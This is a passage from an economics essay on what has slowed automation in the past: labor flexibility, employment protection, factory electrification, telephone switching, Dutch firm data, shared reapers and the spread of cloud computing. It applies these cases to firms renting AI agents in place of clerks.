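Historical evidence suggests that firms don't treat workers as perfectly flexible. *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept* (Biddle, 2014) describes how Thor Hultgren, a researcher at the National Bureau of Economic Research, compared output with hours worked in a range of industries. Hours per unit of output fell in 83 of 90 expansions and rose in 70 of 99 contractions. A likely explanation is that firms kept workers they didn't need in bad times because replacing them later would have been expensive, a practice known as labor hoarding. Another possible explanation is that plants run less efficiently below their normal capacity.

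When firms can use labor flexibly, someone else may be paying for that flexibility. Biddle recounts the economist J. M. Clark's 1923 argument that keeping a workforce healthy and trained costs money whether or not people are working, so an employer that lays people off leaves much of that cost to others. In the busy-day example, the workers still have to eat on quiet days. If they insisted on more than $16 a unit on busy days to make up for the idle ones, their pay would average more than $800 a day, and the firm would buy machines for the peaks as well. Human labor that firms buy by the task comes closest to the free flexibility in the model, and it depends on workers accepting periods without paid work.

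### Severance, notice and employment protection

Laws and contracts that require firms to pay idle workers can make labor even less flexible, which can give firms a reason to replace those workers with machines. If the firm in the example had to pay its busy-day workers in full on quiet days, they would cost $1,000 a day instead of $500, and machines would be cheaper. Machines would also be cheaper if quiet-day pay were more than 60% of the normal rate.

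Severance pay and notice periods also affect when firms switch to agents. Suppose agents now cost $56,000 a year, the clerk would otherwise stay four more years, and dismissal requires six months' severance, or $30,000. Dismissing the clerk would save $4,000 a year, or $16,000 in total, which is less than the severance, so the firm keeps the clerk. Without severance, it would switch at once. But the same rule makes the next clerk more expensive to hire. If the firm thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each year that it will have to pay the $30,000, it should add $3,000 a year to the cost of a new hire, which brings the total to $66,000. The firm could then save money by filling the vacancy with agents even if they cost $65,000, which is more than a clerk's wage.

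Fornino and Manera find both effects when they add hiring and firing costs to their model. They compare a flexible labor market with a rigid one after the price of robots falls suddenly to zero. At first, employment falls more slowly in the rigid market. After about ten years it drops below employment in the flexible market, and the rigid market ends up almost fully automated, while the flexible one keeps more of its workers. Most of the long-run loss appears even when workers are still less costly to adjust than robots.

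Protection doesn't always delay the replacement of workers, either. If the price of robots falls gradually and firms see it coming, those in the rigid market start replacing workers earlier, because large layoffs are especially expensive for them and they spread the cuts over more years. The simulations are illustrative. They hold wages fixed and use parameters that do not come from data, so the ten-year figure is not a forecast.

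In the model, employment protection does harm in the long run because it removes workers' one advantage over robots, which is that firms can adjust their number more easily. Workers don't have this advantage over AI agents, which a firm can start and stop in minutes. Making it easier to dismiss people would therefore do little to save their jobs. The delay from severance and notice would be a larger part of the effect of employment protection, though protection would still discourage hiring.

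Evidence on real labor laws is mixed. Manera and Uccioli's *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (2024) studies European reforms between 2000 and 2016 that substantially loosened protection for temporary workers. Among innovative firms, the share that introduced new products then rose by 15% relative to its earlier level, while the share that specialized in improving processes fell by 35%. That fits the long-run prediction, since the process improvements were mainly meant to cut labor costs. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2025) find that, of about 10,450 Italian firms, those that invested more in automation also made more use of flexible contracts. This is consistent with firms using machines for steady work and short-term workers for the peaks.

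Comparisons between countries mostly suggest the opposite. In an earlier paper, Traverso and colleagues (2021) studied 19 Western countries from 2006 to 2016 and found fewer industrial robots where dismissal rules were stricter. They suggest that firing costs make the investment riskier because a firm can't be sure of recovering what it spends on the change. Fornino and Manera cite research that links stronger unions to more robots, but unions do more than make dismissal difficult. They also raise wages, for example. Because countries differ in many other ways, the European reforms are probably a better test of the effects of job protection, though the evidence from them concerns the kind of innovation, not the number of robots.

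For AI, the short-run delay may matter more at present. Canton (2026), in *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption*, finds that firms, especially large established ones, use less AI in countries with stricter employment protection. The link is weaker for modular digital technologies, which a firm can add without much restructuring. Canton classes AI as a technology that requires a lot of restructuring. If a firm could give AI agents one task at a time, they would be closer to modular technologies, and dismissal rules would slow their adoption less.

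## What slowed automation in the past

If sunk capital was the main thing that slowed automation, firms with plenty of money or no old equipment should have switched quickly. If reorganizing the work was the harder part, even those firms should have been slow. Electric motors in American factories, automatic switching in the American telephone network and recent automation at Dutch firms each allow some version of this test.

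### Electric motors in factories

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned line shafts, long metal rods that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

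At first, factories electrified only the source of power and kept the shafts and belts that carried it to the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Later, under group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so a firm could run one department at night without turning the shafts everywhere else. Unit drive eliminated the shafts and gave each machine its own motor.

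The inventor Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, but motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899. They passed half by 1919 according to Devine, or in the 1920s according to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Multiplying Devine's shares by his totals shows what happened to the older kinds of power:

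| Year | Total capacity (million horsepower) | Share from motors | Motors (million) | Steam and water power without motors (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | under 5% | about 0.5 | about 9.4 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 25% | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 53% | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 33.7 | 9.5 |

Between 1909 and 1919, motor capacity more than tripled, while non-motor capacity hardly changed. Motors gained share mostly because manufacturers added them as industry grew, and much less because they scrapped steam engines. These are net totals, so some firms may have scrapped engines while others installed new ones. The motor share is also somewhat inflated, because a motor that drives one machine has to handle that machine's heaviest load. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines.

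Salter's rule explains why a firm would keep its steam engine. Devine puts energy at between 0.5% and 3% of production costs, so a hypothetical factory with total costs of $1 million a year would spend at most $30,000 on it. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, which would save the factory up to $7,500 a year. If the motors, wiring and generator cost $100,000, interest at 10% would be $10,000 a year, more than the savings, so the firm should keep its steam engine. The owner of a new factory has to buy a power system anyway. If an engine and shafts would cost $80,000, going electric adds only $20,000, or $2,000 a year in interest. That is less than the $7,500 it could save, so electricity is the better choice.

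David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption of electric power in factories before the 1920s largely to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Devine likewise finds that electric utilities had less success selling to firms that already generated their own power, because few manufacturers would write off working equipment early. One shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn line shafts in 1962.

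But saving fuel was a small part of electricity's eventual benefit. At a meeting in 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. They could place machines in the order of the work, move heavy pieces with overhead cranes where belts had been in the way, and run each machine at a steadier speed. The reports came from enthusiasts and probably overstate the typical gain. But if the invented factory pays $400,000 a year in wages, a 20% gain would let it make the same goods with a sixth fewer hours of work and save about $67,000 a year. At 10% interest, that would justify spending up to $670,000 on the change, so a firm that knew how to get such a gain had good reason to scrap a working steam engine.

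Buying electric motors was not enough to get the full benefit of electrification. David and Wright describe how unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, made it possible to lay out a factory on a single floor, with materials moving steadily from one machine to the next. A firm in an old multistory building, with walls strong enough to hold up drive shafts, might need a new building to do the same. Because reorganizing was partly a construction project, its difficulty is hard to separate from the cost of capital here.

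Old capital can't explain why new factories were also slow to adopt unit drive, because their owners had no old shafts to protect. Some firms designed new factories around group drive in the 1890s, yet unit drive became the usual kind of electric drive only after World War I. In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines, mainly because it required extra motor capacity. Machine tools also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted just 30% of their products to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook describes building the motor into the machine as no more than a trend. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it difficult to say whether group or unit drive was better without knowing all of a factory's operating conditions. The price of motors explains some of the delay in new factories, and unsuitable machines and uncertainty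 about the best method explain much of the rest.

Another capital barrier was the cost of a power plant, which some small firms couldn't afford. Many had rented both floor space in large buildings and power from the landlord's shaft. Manufacturers generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves in 1909, but utilities supplied 57% of it by 1919. In some places, small firms were the main source of growth in demand for utility power.

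Factory owners finally retired a lot of steam and water power in the 1920s, when capacity without motors fell by nearly a third. By then, utility rates had fallen substantially in real terms after 1914–1917, the investment climate was good, and hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Each of these changes would lead a firm to replace old plant sooner under Salter's rule, so we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed. David thinks the overall pace depended on how easily firms could alter the technology and organization around the motor.

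Old capital probably explains much of the delay in existing factories, but much less of it in new ones. Factory electrification is weaker evidence about the displacement of workers than about adoption, because motors mainly replaced engines, shafts and belts. Telephone switching is more direct evidence about displacement, because the machines did the work of telephone operators.

### Telephone switchboards

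Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. In the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and more than half of its workers were operators, mostly young women who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The company replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, California.

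Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, chose this case partly because a shortage of money can't explain the slow automation. AT&T had good access to capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment. Regulators based its permitted profits on its capital, which gave it a reason to prefer machines even if being a regulated monopoly made it less careful about costs. Newspapers often reported that rates went up when a town switched to dial.

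The first 30 years of delay were partly due to switches that weren't good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s produced no real savings and no better service than operators gave. Automatic switching didn't match operators on speed and errors until the late 1910s. In 1917 the company began recommending it for large cities with several exchanges, where its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

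The other obstacle was that so much of the business depended on operators. They helped callers who didn't know a number, timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing. Telephones, directories and the numbering system were all designed for calls answered by an operator. To remove the operator from local calls, AT&T had to rewire exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings, issue new telephones and directories, find other ways to handle information and emergency calls, and teach the public to dial. Callers in large cities had always asked for an exchange by name, and a dial with only numbers didn't let them do this. Letters were therefore printed beside the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the name.

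Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block automation. A firm has several activities, such as billing and repairs. Each requires a task of its own and also a shared task, which here is connecting calls. Automating either task cuts the cost of an activity by α/2. Using the same method for both tasks, whether manual or automatic, cuts it by a further β, because the two then fit together. If an activity would otherwise cost 1, its cost is

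1 − β if both tasks are manual,

1 − α/2 if only the shared task is automatic, and

1 − α − β if both are automatic.

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, the running cost is 0.85 with operators and manual methods throughout. Automating only the switchboard raises it to 0.90, while automating everything lowers it to 0.65. A firm with ten activities has to automate the switchboard and the separate tasks of three activities before its running cost falls below 0.85, and it needs all eleven changes to get the full saving. Whenever β is greater than α/2, the firm should not automate the shared task alone, even if the machine is free.

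This is the hardest result in the historical literature to reconcile with the claim about renting. When a firm's activities depend on each other, it has to change several of them together, so the investment is lumpy even if each machine is small, cheap and returnable. For example, renting the switch would not have made it more useful to a telephone company whose customers had no dials.

Records of the telephone workforce fit this account. Feigenbaum and Gross combined census data with newspaper reports of when towns switched to dial. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the switch cut the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%, while the numbers of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers grew. These shifts confirm that the work changed well beyond the switchboard, but they don't show that the need for those changes caused the delay. That conclusion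 rests mainly on company documents, which describe the problems in detail but don't estimate their cost.

Interdependence can't easily explain why AT&T then took almost 60 more years to finish. It developed a standard procedure for converting an exchange, and by 1930 dial service had reached 32% of its system. The Depression and World War II slowed the work, but not for long enough to account for the rest. The size of the market was far more important:

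| Rank by population in 1910 | Share of cities with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

Large exchanges gained more from automation because manual switching became harder as they grew. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. Suppose that automatic switching saves $1 a year for every 1,000 possible connections, and that equipment for the larger exchange costs $20,000 a year. The larger exchange saves $50,000 and should automate. The smaller one saves only $500. It would lose money even if it could rent a tenth of the equipment for $2,000, so the main problem isn't that the equipment can't be divided. Tying savings to possible connections probably exaggerates the difference between the exchanges, since most people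 call only a few numbers, but the larger exchange would still gain more.

Some of the earliest automatic exchanges were nevertheless in small rural places, where independent companies found it hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. Automation could help a small exchange a lot if it would otherwise have had no service at night. It became worthwhile for AT&T's small exchanges as the equipment improved and towns grew.

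Telephone automation also took decades in Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. Capital mattered everywhere, because each exchange needed enough calls to pay for its equipment. But AT&T had ample capital and still waited 30 years to begin. During that time it lacked a switch that worked well and a business that could use one.

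### Dutch firms since 2000

Both of these cases involve heavy equipment. For more recent automation, *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) uses firms' reports of their automation spending in an annual Dutch survey. The data cover 35,567 firms in every private industry except finance from 2000 to 2016. The average firm spent about €1,000 per worker a year, or 0.44% of its other costs, but almost a third of the annual reports showed no spending.

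To find out whether this spending comes in bursts, the researchers define an automation spike as a year in which a firm spends at least three times as much on automation as it does on average in its other years. A firm that usually spends €30,000 a year would have a spike if it spent €90,000. Over the 17 years, 29% of the firms had at least one spike, and four-fifths of those had only one.

The theory of waiting predicts this pattern of rare, large spending when costs are sunk and lumpy. It is less clear that machines caused the pattern. The survey defines automation costs as payments to outside specialists for automation services, such as setting up warehouse systems, self-service checkouts or automated customer service. Bessen and colleagues suggest that the costs a firm couldn't recover included worker training and custom software, and that reorganizing production added a fixed cost to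 each change. They didn't measure these costs separately, but if they are right, automation spending can be lumpy even when a firm buys much of its automation as a service.

The other 71% of firms had no spike. Many of them spent on automation more steadily, so lumpy investment is common but far from universal. Some spikes are also small. A firm that normally spends 0.1% of its costs on automation would reach the threshold by spending 0.3% in one year, which could be a single modest project.

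Bessen and colleagues also used these spikes to study what happened to workers. They looked at people who had been with a firm for at least three years when it automated, and compared them with similar people at firms that had their own spike at least five years later. This avoids a comparison with firms that never had a spike, which tend to grow more slowly. The published version of the study (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers at the automating firms lost wages worth 9% of one year's earnings over five years, because they worked fewer days. The losses were larger in small firms and among older and middle-educated workers.

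Displacement was much more gradual than the spending. In the 2020 draft, which put the total loss slightly higher, at 10%, the yearly loss grew from about 1% of earnings in the year of the spike to about 3% four years later. Permanent contracts may have made dismissals expensive, or the new systems may have taken time to work properly. Either way, a large one-off purchase of automation doesn't necessarily lead to sudden layoffs, because a firm can still shed its workers a few at a time.

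Spikes in computer investment caused no such losses, though they were more common. Among the 25,107 firms with data on both, 52% had a computer spike and 28% had an automation spike. A burst of investment therefore does not in itself harm workers, and the effect depends more on what the technology does. The comparison does not show whether owning equipment slows adoption, because the computer figures combine purchased, leased and rented machines and exclude software.

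Newer Dutch evidence gives some reason for caution about the size of workers' losses. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) finds that between 2009 and 2020, robots reduced earnings and employment for workers whose tasks they could take over, such as manual workers in routine jobs, while other workers gained. About half of these effects came from differences between the workers, because firms that adopt robots tend to hire people who would have earned more anyway. Bessen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following the same people over time and matching them on earlier earnings, but their data don't include occupations. Their 9% is therefore an average that may combine large losses for some workers with gains for others.

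### How strong the capital brake was

If firms could have rented machines and returned them, the need for capital would have held back automation less, but other obstacles would have remained. Factory owners could have tried motors at less risk, but they would still have had working steam engines and buildings designed for shafts. In 1905, Detroit's local utility offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them for free, but utilities in general still found it hard to win over firms with their own power plants. AT&T would have gained almost nothing from renting before 1919. The Dutch firms were already paying outsiders for services, and many still automated in bursts.

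So the historical proposition holds, but in a weaker form than the claim about elastic AI labor requires. Sunk capital delayed automation most where a firm already had working equipment and the new method was only slightly cheaper to run. It mattered less where the new method offered large gains that a firm could get only by changing how it worked. There is stronger evidence that the need to reorganize slowed automation, because this delay also appears where capital was plentiful or the factory was new. But the size of that effect is more uncertain, because none of these studies measured what reorganization cost, and "organization" can easily become a name for whatever part of a delay the price of machines doesn't explain.

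Electrification and telephone switching are also famous partly because they took so long, which makes them a poor sample of technology in general. Hybrid seed corn, which Feigenbaum and Gross give as a contrast, required no dramatic changes in farming, and farmers adopted it quickly where it suited local conditions. It didn't require a new factory either, so its quick adoption fits both explanations.

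How much renting would speed up automation therefore depends on how closely a task is tied to others. If an AI agent can process invoices as they already arrive and produce the same records the clerks did, little else has to change, and the price and risk of the machine may have been the main obstacle. But if suppliers, auditors and the sales department all have to work differently first, the firm is closer to AT&T's position in 1900, and a cheap contract it can cancel at any time removes only a small part of the delay.

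## What happened when equipment could be rented

If having to buy machines slowed automation, adoption should have been faster wherever people could rent them. Midwestern farmers could sometimes hire a harvesting machine by the acre in the 1850s, and businesses have been able to rent computers by the hour since 2006.

### Reapers by the acre

The mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain, did the work of many harvest hands. The inventor Obed Hussey sold his first one in 1833. Farmers did not take up reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s, as Olmstead (1975) notes in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*.

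In 1966, the economic historian Paul David attributed this delay to the size of farms. A reaper cost the same whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, but the wages it saved grew with the acreage. If owning a reaper cost $30 a year and saved 75 cents an acre, a farmer would need at least 40 acres of grain to justify buying one.

This calculation assumes that every farmer who used a reaper had to own a whole one, but Olmstead found that many didn't. About a quarter of McCormick reaper buyers in 1854 and 1859 registered two owners, usually with different surnames, and he thought that informal sharing and hiring were even more common. According to one comment from 1852, hiring a reaper cost 50 to 75 cents an acre. In the example, two neighbors with 20 acres each could share a machine, and a farmer with ten acres would save $1.50 by hiring one at 60 cents an acre. *Beyond the threshold* (1995),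 which uses data on early adopters, also questions whether northern farms were self-contained.

Farm size was therefore not a strict barrier. But most reapers seem to have had a single owner, and the evidence of sharing comes from the 1850s, when adoption was already speeding up. Sharing may have helped then, but a lack of it doesn't obviously explain the two slow decades before. Early reapers also worked less well than later ones, which would have put off renters as well as buyers. Similarly, many farms used horses and tractors side by side for years, largely because early tractors couldn't do every job, according to Olmstead's *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*.

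Sharing a reaper also had a limit, because neighbors' grain ripens at about the same time. If a reaper cuts 12 acres a day and the harvest lasts ten days, the reaper can serve three farms with 40 acres of grain each. A fourth farmer needs another machine, however good the rental terms are. Renting saves the most equipment when customers are busy at different times, which is more often true of businesses that use computers.

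### From buying servers to paying by the hour

Until the mid-2000s, a company that wanted to run a large website had to buy servers, the computers that store its data and respond to its visitors. It had to buy enough for a surge in demand that might never come, which left much of the equipment idle most of the time. In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power, using technology it had developed for its own online shop. Customers could start with a small amount and add more as they grew. This kind of service is called cloud computing.

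Suppose a company needs 10 servers for nine hours out of ten and 50 servers for the other hour. If owning a server costs 10 cents an hour, whether or not the company uses it, owning 50 costs $5 an hour. The company uses 14 servers on average, so renting at 25 cents per server per hour would cost an average of $3.50 an hour. Renting is cheaper even though each hour of use costs two and a half times as much. If the company needed all 50 servers all the time, renting would cost $12.50 an hour, and owning would be cheaper.

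*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) describes how the file-storage company Dropbox, which started in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved them to its own to save money. One of its vice presidents explained that "nobody is running a cloud business as a charity," meaning that cloud providers charge more than their costs.

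### Cheaper experiments

Ewens and colleagues studied how renting servers changed the way investors fund new companies. Venture capitalists usually invest in stages, so that they can abandon a startup if the first stage goes badly. Let X be the cost of the first stage and Y the cost of the second. If the first stage succeeds, the startup has a probability p of eventually being worth V. The first stage is then worth funding only if its own chance of success is at least

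X / (p × V − Y)

In one example, a startup's first stage costs $4 million and its second costs $10 million. A startup that gets through the first stage has a 40% chance of being worth $100 million, so its expected value at that point is $30 million after subtracting the cost of the second stage. To break even, investors need the chance of first-stage success to be at least 4/30, or about 13%. If renting servers cuts the cost of the first stage to $2 million, the minimum falls to about 7%, and investors can fund a startup with a 10% chance that they would previously have turned down.

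To test this, the researchers looked at the first funding rounds of 8,961 startups between 2002 and 2010. They compared industries that could make good use of rented servers, such as software and online retail, with industries that couldn't, such as drugs and semiconductors. After 2006, first rounds in the industries suited to rented servers shrank by 15% to 27% relative to the others, a drop of roughly $670,000 to $1.3 million. But startups that survived at least three years raised as much in total as before. They could raise more of it later, once they knew whether the business worked.

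Investors responded by making nearly twice as many first investments a year in the affected industries. They were less likely to take a seat on a startup's board and more likely to abandon it after one round. The startups that got a second round rose in value by nearly 20% more than comparable ones elsewhere, which suggests that investors were backing more long shots, not simply worse companies.

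The comparison would be misleading if something else had changed funding for online businesses at the same time. The results hold when the researchers exclude companies connected with the iPhone's app store, and the researchers argue that the financial crisis can't explain the results either. They classified whole industries, including startups that made little use of rented servers, so they probably underestimate the effect on startups that used them more.

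These results fit the theory of option value closely. They also suggest that when firms can rent AI agents and risk little by trying them, they will try them even on tasks where the agents will probably fail, and then drop many of the projects. The rate of abandoned projects would therefore be a poor guide to how many workers agents will eventually replace.

### Young firms gained the most

The effect of cloud computing on the firms that used it is harder to measure, since a firm may adopt cloud services because it is already growing. *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2025) gets around this problem by using the spread of fiber broadband in Britain. Fast connections make cloud services much more useful. Fiber reached some telephone exchanges years before others, and it was much slower for firms at the end of a long cable. Similar firms therefore had different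 access to the cloud for reasons that had little to do with their prospects.

The study covers 8,251 firms in 2008, 2013 and 2015. Among firms aged ten or under in 2008, adopting cloud services raised employment by 14.3% a year and sales by 15.9% a year. Older firms didn't grow measurably, but they closed some sites and became slightly more productive.

The estimate for young firms is surprisingly large. At 14.3% a year, a firm would be about two and a half times as big after seven years. This is partly because the average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so a few new hires were a large percentage increase. The estimate also applies only to firms that adopted cloud services because fiber arrived, and these may have had more to gain than most.

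Firms that adopted cloud services also cut their own IT investment per employee by 42%, as expected if they were renting equipment they would otherwise have bought. But the cut was concentrated in older firms, which reduced this investment by 48%. DeStefano and colleagues found no significant cut among young firms. So the firms that saved on equipment were not the ones that grew. Young firms may have had little equipment to replace, in which case renting gave them computing power they would otherwise have gone without.

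Young and old American factories differed in a similar way. *Economies Before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2025) used census data on about 26,600 manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. In plants up to five years old, doubling spending on outside IT services was associated with about 0.5% more sales, holding other inputs constant, while older plants showed no gain on average.

Renting also seems to have helped young plants survive. Those that spent about 2.7 times as much on outside IT services were 4.9% less likely to close, while those that owned about 2.7 times as much IT equipment were 4.6% more likely to close. These are small changes to an average yearly closure rate of 14.7%, and the result for rented IT is only weakly statistically significant. Among older plants, owning equipment was associated with a lower risk of closing.

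The data don't separate cloud computing from other outside IT services. However, young plants began to benefit only after 2009, around when cloud services became good enough for ordinary businesses. Several statistical methods with different assumptions also give a positive effect, although its size varies a lot.

The most useful finding for the argument about sunk costs is that renting helped more when business was hard to predict. In less predictable industries, doubling outside IT spending went with about 1% more sales for young plants and a small gain for older ones. In more predictable industries, older plants that rented did slightly worse. Jin and McElheran found no sign that renting helped more when firms had trouble raising money. The benefit came mostly from flexibility, which is consistent with option value, and much less from avoiding a large bill.

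*Scaling Up to the Cloud* (2024) uses lightning as another source of chance variation in who adopts cloud services. Lightning damages IT equipment and interrupts internet connections, which makes cloud services less attractive in stormy places. Jin and McElheran also cite recent evidence that cloud services favor the growth of smaller firms.

### Nineteen years to reach half of businesses

Cloud computing spread slowly, even though firms could start with a small monthly bill. In 2014, eight years after Amazon launched its cloud services, only 17.8% of businesses in the European Union paid for cloud services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade*. The share reached 52.7% in 2025, an average increase of about three percentage points a year.

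Large firms adopted cloud computing much sooner than small ones. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 85% of large businesses used it, compared with 52% of small and medium-sized ones. In the United States, *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that 34% of firms used cloud computing between 2016 and 2018, but that those firms employed 61.8% of workers. Most workers were therefore at firms that used the technology well before most firms did.

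These figures count any paid use of cloud services, so a firm that pays for cloud email counts as a user even if it runs everything else on its own servers. Of the European businesses that buy cloud services, 85% use them for email and 72% for storing files.

It took almost as long for half of firms to pay for email as it took the reaper to go from its first sale to its first wave of popularity. Electric motors took about 34 years to go from the first reliable models to supplying half of factory power, but that is a much harder threshold to reach. The comparison shows that adoption can take decades even when firms don't have to buy the equipment, but it can't show how much time renting saved.

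The American survey asked firms what had limited their use of each technology. If buying equipment were the main barrier, firms that didn't use robots should have complained about cost and capital more often than firms that didn't use the cloud. These are the answers of non-users, who could choose more than one reason:

| Reason | Cloud computing | Robotics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 44% | 50% | 49% |
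| Too expensive | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Concerns about safety or security | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Lack of skilled people | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Lack of capital | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Nothing limited adoption | 42% | 41% | 41% |

Firms gave the same answers about cost and capital for the cloud, which they can rent by the hour, as for robots, which they usually have to buy. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that capital is the main barrier to automation. A firm that has never seriously considered robots may call them inapplicable without knowing what they cost. Firms that use a technology know its problems better, and 7% of those using robots mentioned a lack of capital, compared with 2% of those using the cloud.

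Old equipment explains some of the delay, because Salter's rule applies to servers too. Even when its servers wear out, a firm may not move to the cloud. Suppose new servers would cost $70,000 a year in total and a cloud service $60,000. If the firm has to spend $50,000 to adapt its software and move its data, it will take five years to recover that money, so it might buy new servers instead. A startup doesn't have this expense, because it has no existing software or data to move.

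Some other obstacles were outside the firm's control. British firms without fiber often couldn't send data to the cloud fast enough for it to be useful. Privacy concerns made health care companies slower to deliver services online. A bank or hospital that moves its records also has to agree with the provider on where to keep them and who is liable if they leak, which can take longer than setting up the servers. Among American firms that already used the cloud, 7% mentioned security as a limit on using it more.

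Firms also had to change their records and habits to benefit much from renting servers. ITIF (2021), an American technology policy institute, describes a Census Bureau study of more than 850,000 firms. Those that only digitized their information or only bought cloud services were less than 5% more likely to introduce a new product or process. Doing both was more effective.

### How a metered bill becomes a fixed one

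Cloud providers charge less to customers who commit to a certain amount of use, often for one or three years. The provider gets a predictable income. The customer takes on some of the risk that the equipment will be idle, and can lose much of the flexibility that attracted it to renting.

Suppose a server costs $1 an hour on demand, or 60 cents an hour with a three-year commitment, payable whether or not the customer uses it. Committing is cheaper for any server the customer will use more than 60% of the time. A company that always needs 100 servers, and another 50 for one hour in ten, should commit to the first 100 and rent the rest on demand. Its bill then averages $65 an hour, compared with $105 if it rented every server on demand. But $60 of that $65 is fixed, so if the company fails after a year, it still owes more than $1 million for the remaining two years.

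By accepting the discount, the company has turned most of a variable cost back into a sunk one. It was confident about its basic needs, so the commitment may not be a mistake. It does mean that elasticity is most valuable to firms that are unsure what they will need, and that firms tend to give it up as they become more certain.

Changing provider can be expensive too. Software that relies on one provider's database or security tools may need rewriting to run on another's, and providers have often charged customers for moving large amounts of data out. If switching would cost $300,000 and save $50,000 a year, a firm has little reason to do it, even if its contract lets it leave at any time. Dropbox left Amazon, but it had unusually strong reasons to because storing files was its whole business.

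The same kind of contract exists for AI. Some cloud companies that host AI models sell reserved capacity at a discount to customers who commit for a month or more, although it is unclear how much of agents' work runs on such terms. In the earlier example, processing 125,000 invoices a year costs $65,000 at 52 cents each. With a 40% discount for a three-year commitment, it would cost $39,000 a year. If the invoices stopped after six months, the firm would still owe $97,500, which is a sunk cost but far less than the $1 million at risk with the machine.

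Like a firm that owns a machine, a firm that has committed to a contract for AI agents has a reason to find them other work when there are fewer invoices to process, and less reason to go back to clerks before the contract ends.

Long commitments may be less attractive for AI than for servers, though. A rented server is nearly as useful in its third year as in its first, but a three-year-old AI model is likely to be far behind the best. So customers will probably prefer short contracts, or ones that let them move to newer models. Whether they can also switch vendors depends on how much set-up they would have to repeat, which is part of an agent's integration cost.

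### Servers mostly replaced other servers

The history of cloud computing is better evidence about adoption than about the displacement of workers, because rented servers mostly replaced servers that firms owned. Weighted by employment, only 24% of American firms that used the cloud did so to automate tasks that workers had performed, compared with 54% of firms that used AI and 66% of those that used robotics, according to Acemoglu and colleagues.

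Most firms also report that cloud computing didn't change how many people they employed. In *Census Bureau’s 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025), U.S. firms that saw a change between 2020 and 2022 were more likely to report an increase. As with robots, these answers can miss job losses at competing firms. Cloud computing probably also displaced some workers within the firms that adopted it, because a company that rents its servers needs fewer people to maintain them.

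This difference could make AI agents spread either faster or slower than the cloud did. They could spread faster because the savings could be much larger. If a firm spends $30,000 a year on computing and $600,000 on clerks, a 20% saving is worth $6,000 on computing and $120,000 on clerks, and the larger sum would justify much more disruption. They could spread slower because a firm that gives clerks' work to agents has to decide who checks it and who deals with the cases that agents can't handle, whereas clerks can go on working as before when their files move to a rented server.

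So far, AI in general is spreading faster than the cloud did. According to Eurostat, the share of EU businesses that use AI rose from 13% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, about twice the cloud's average yearly gain. Much of this use, such as analyzing text, is simpler than the work of agents, and one year is a short period to judge by. AI may also be benefiting from the years firms have already spent moving to the cloud. In the American survey for 2016 to 2018, 86% of the firms that used AI also used cloud computing. A firm that has already digitized its invoices and moved them to a rented server has done some of the work needed before an agent could process them.

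## What gig platforms show about labor bought by the task

Gig platforms are a closer precedent than cloud computing for what happens when firms rent labor, because rented servers mostly replaced other servers. A customer can hire a driver for one trip through Uber, and a firm can hire a translator for one document through Upwork. Neither has any further obligation once the job is done and paid for. If buying labor this way were enough to change how firms work, we would expect firms to have moved a lot of work to platforms before AI agents existed. If firms replace people fastest where they don't have to reorganize, freelancers should lose work to AI before employees do.

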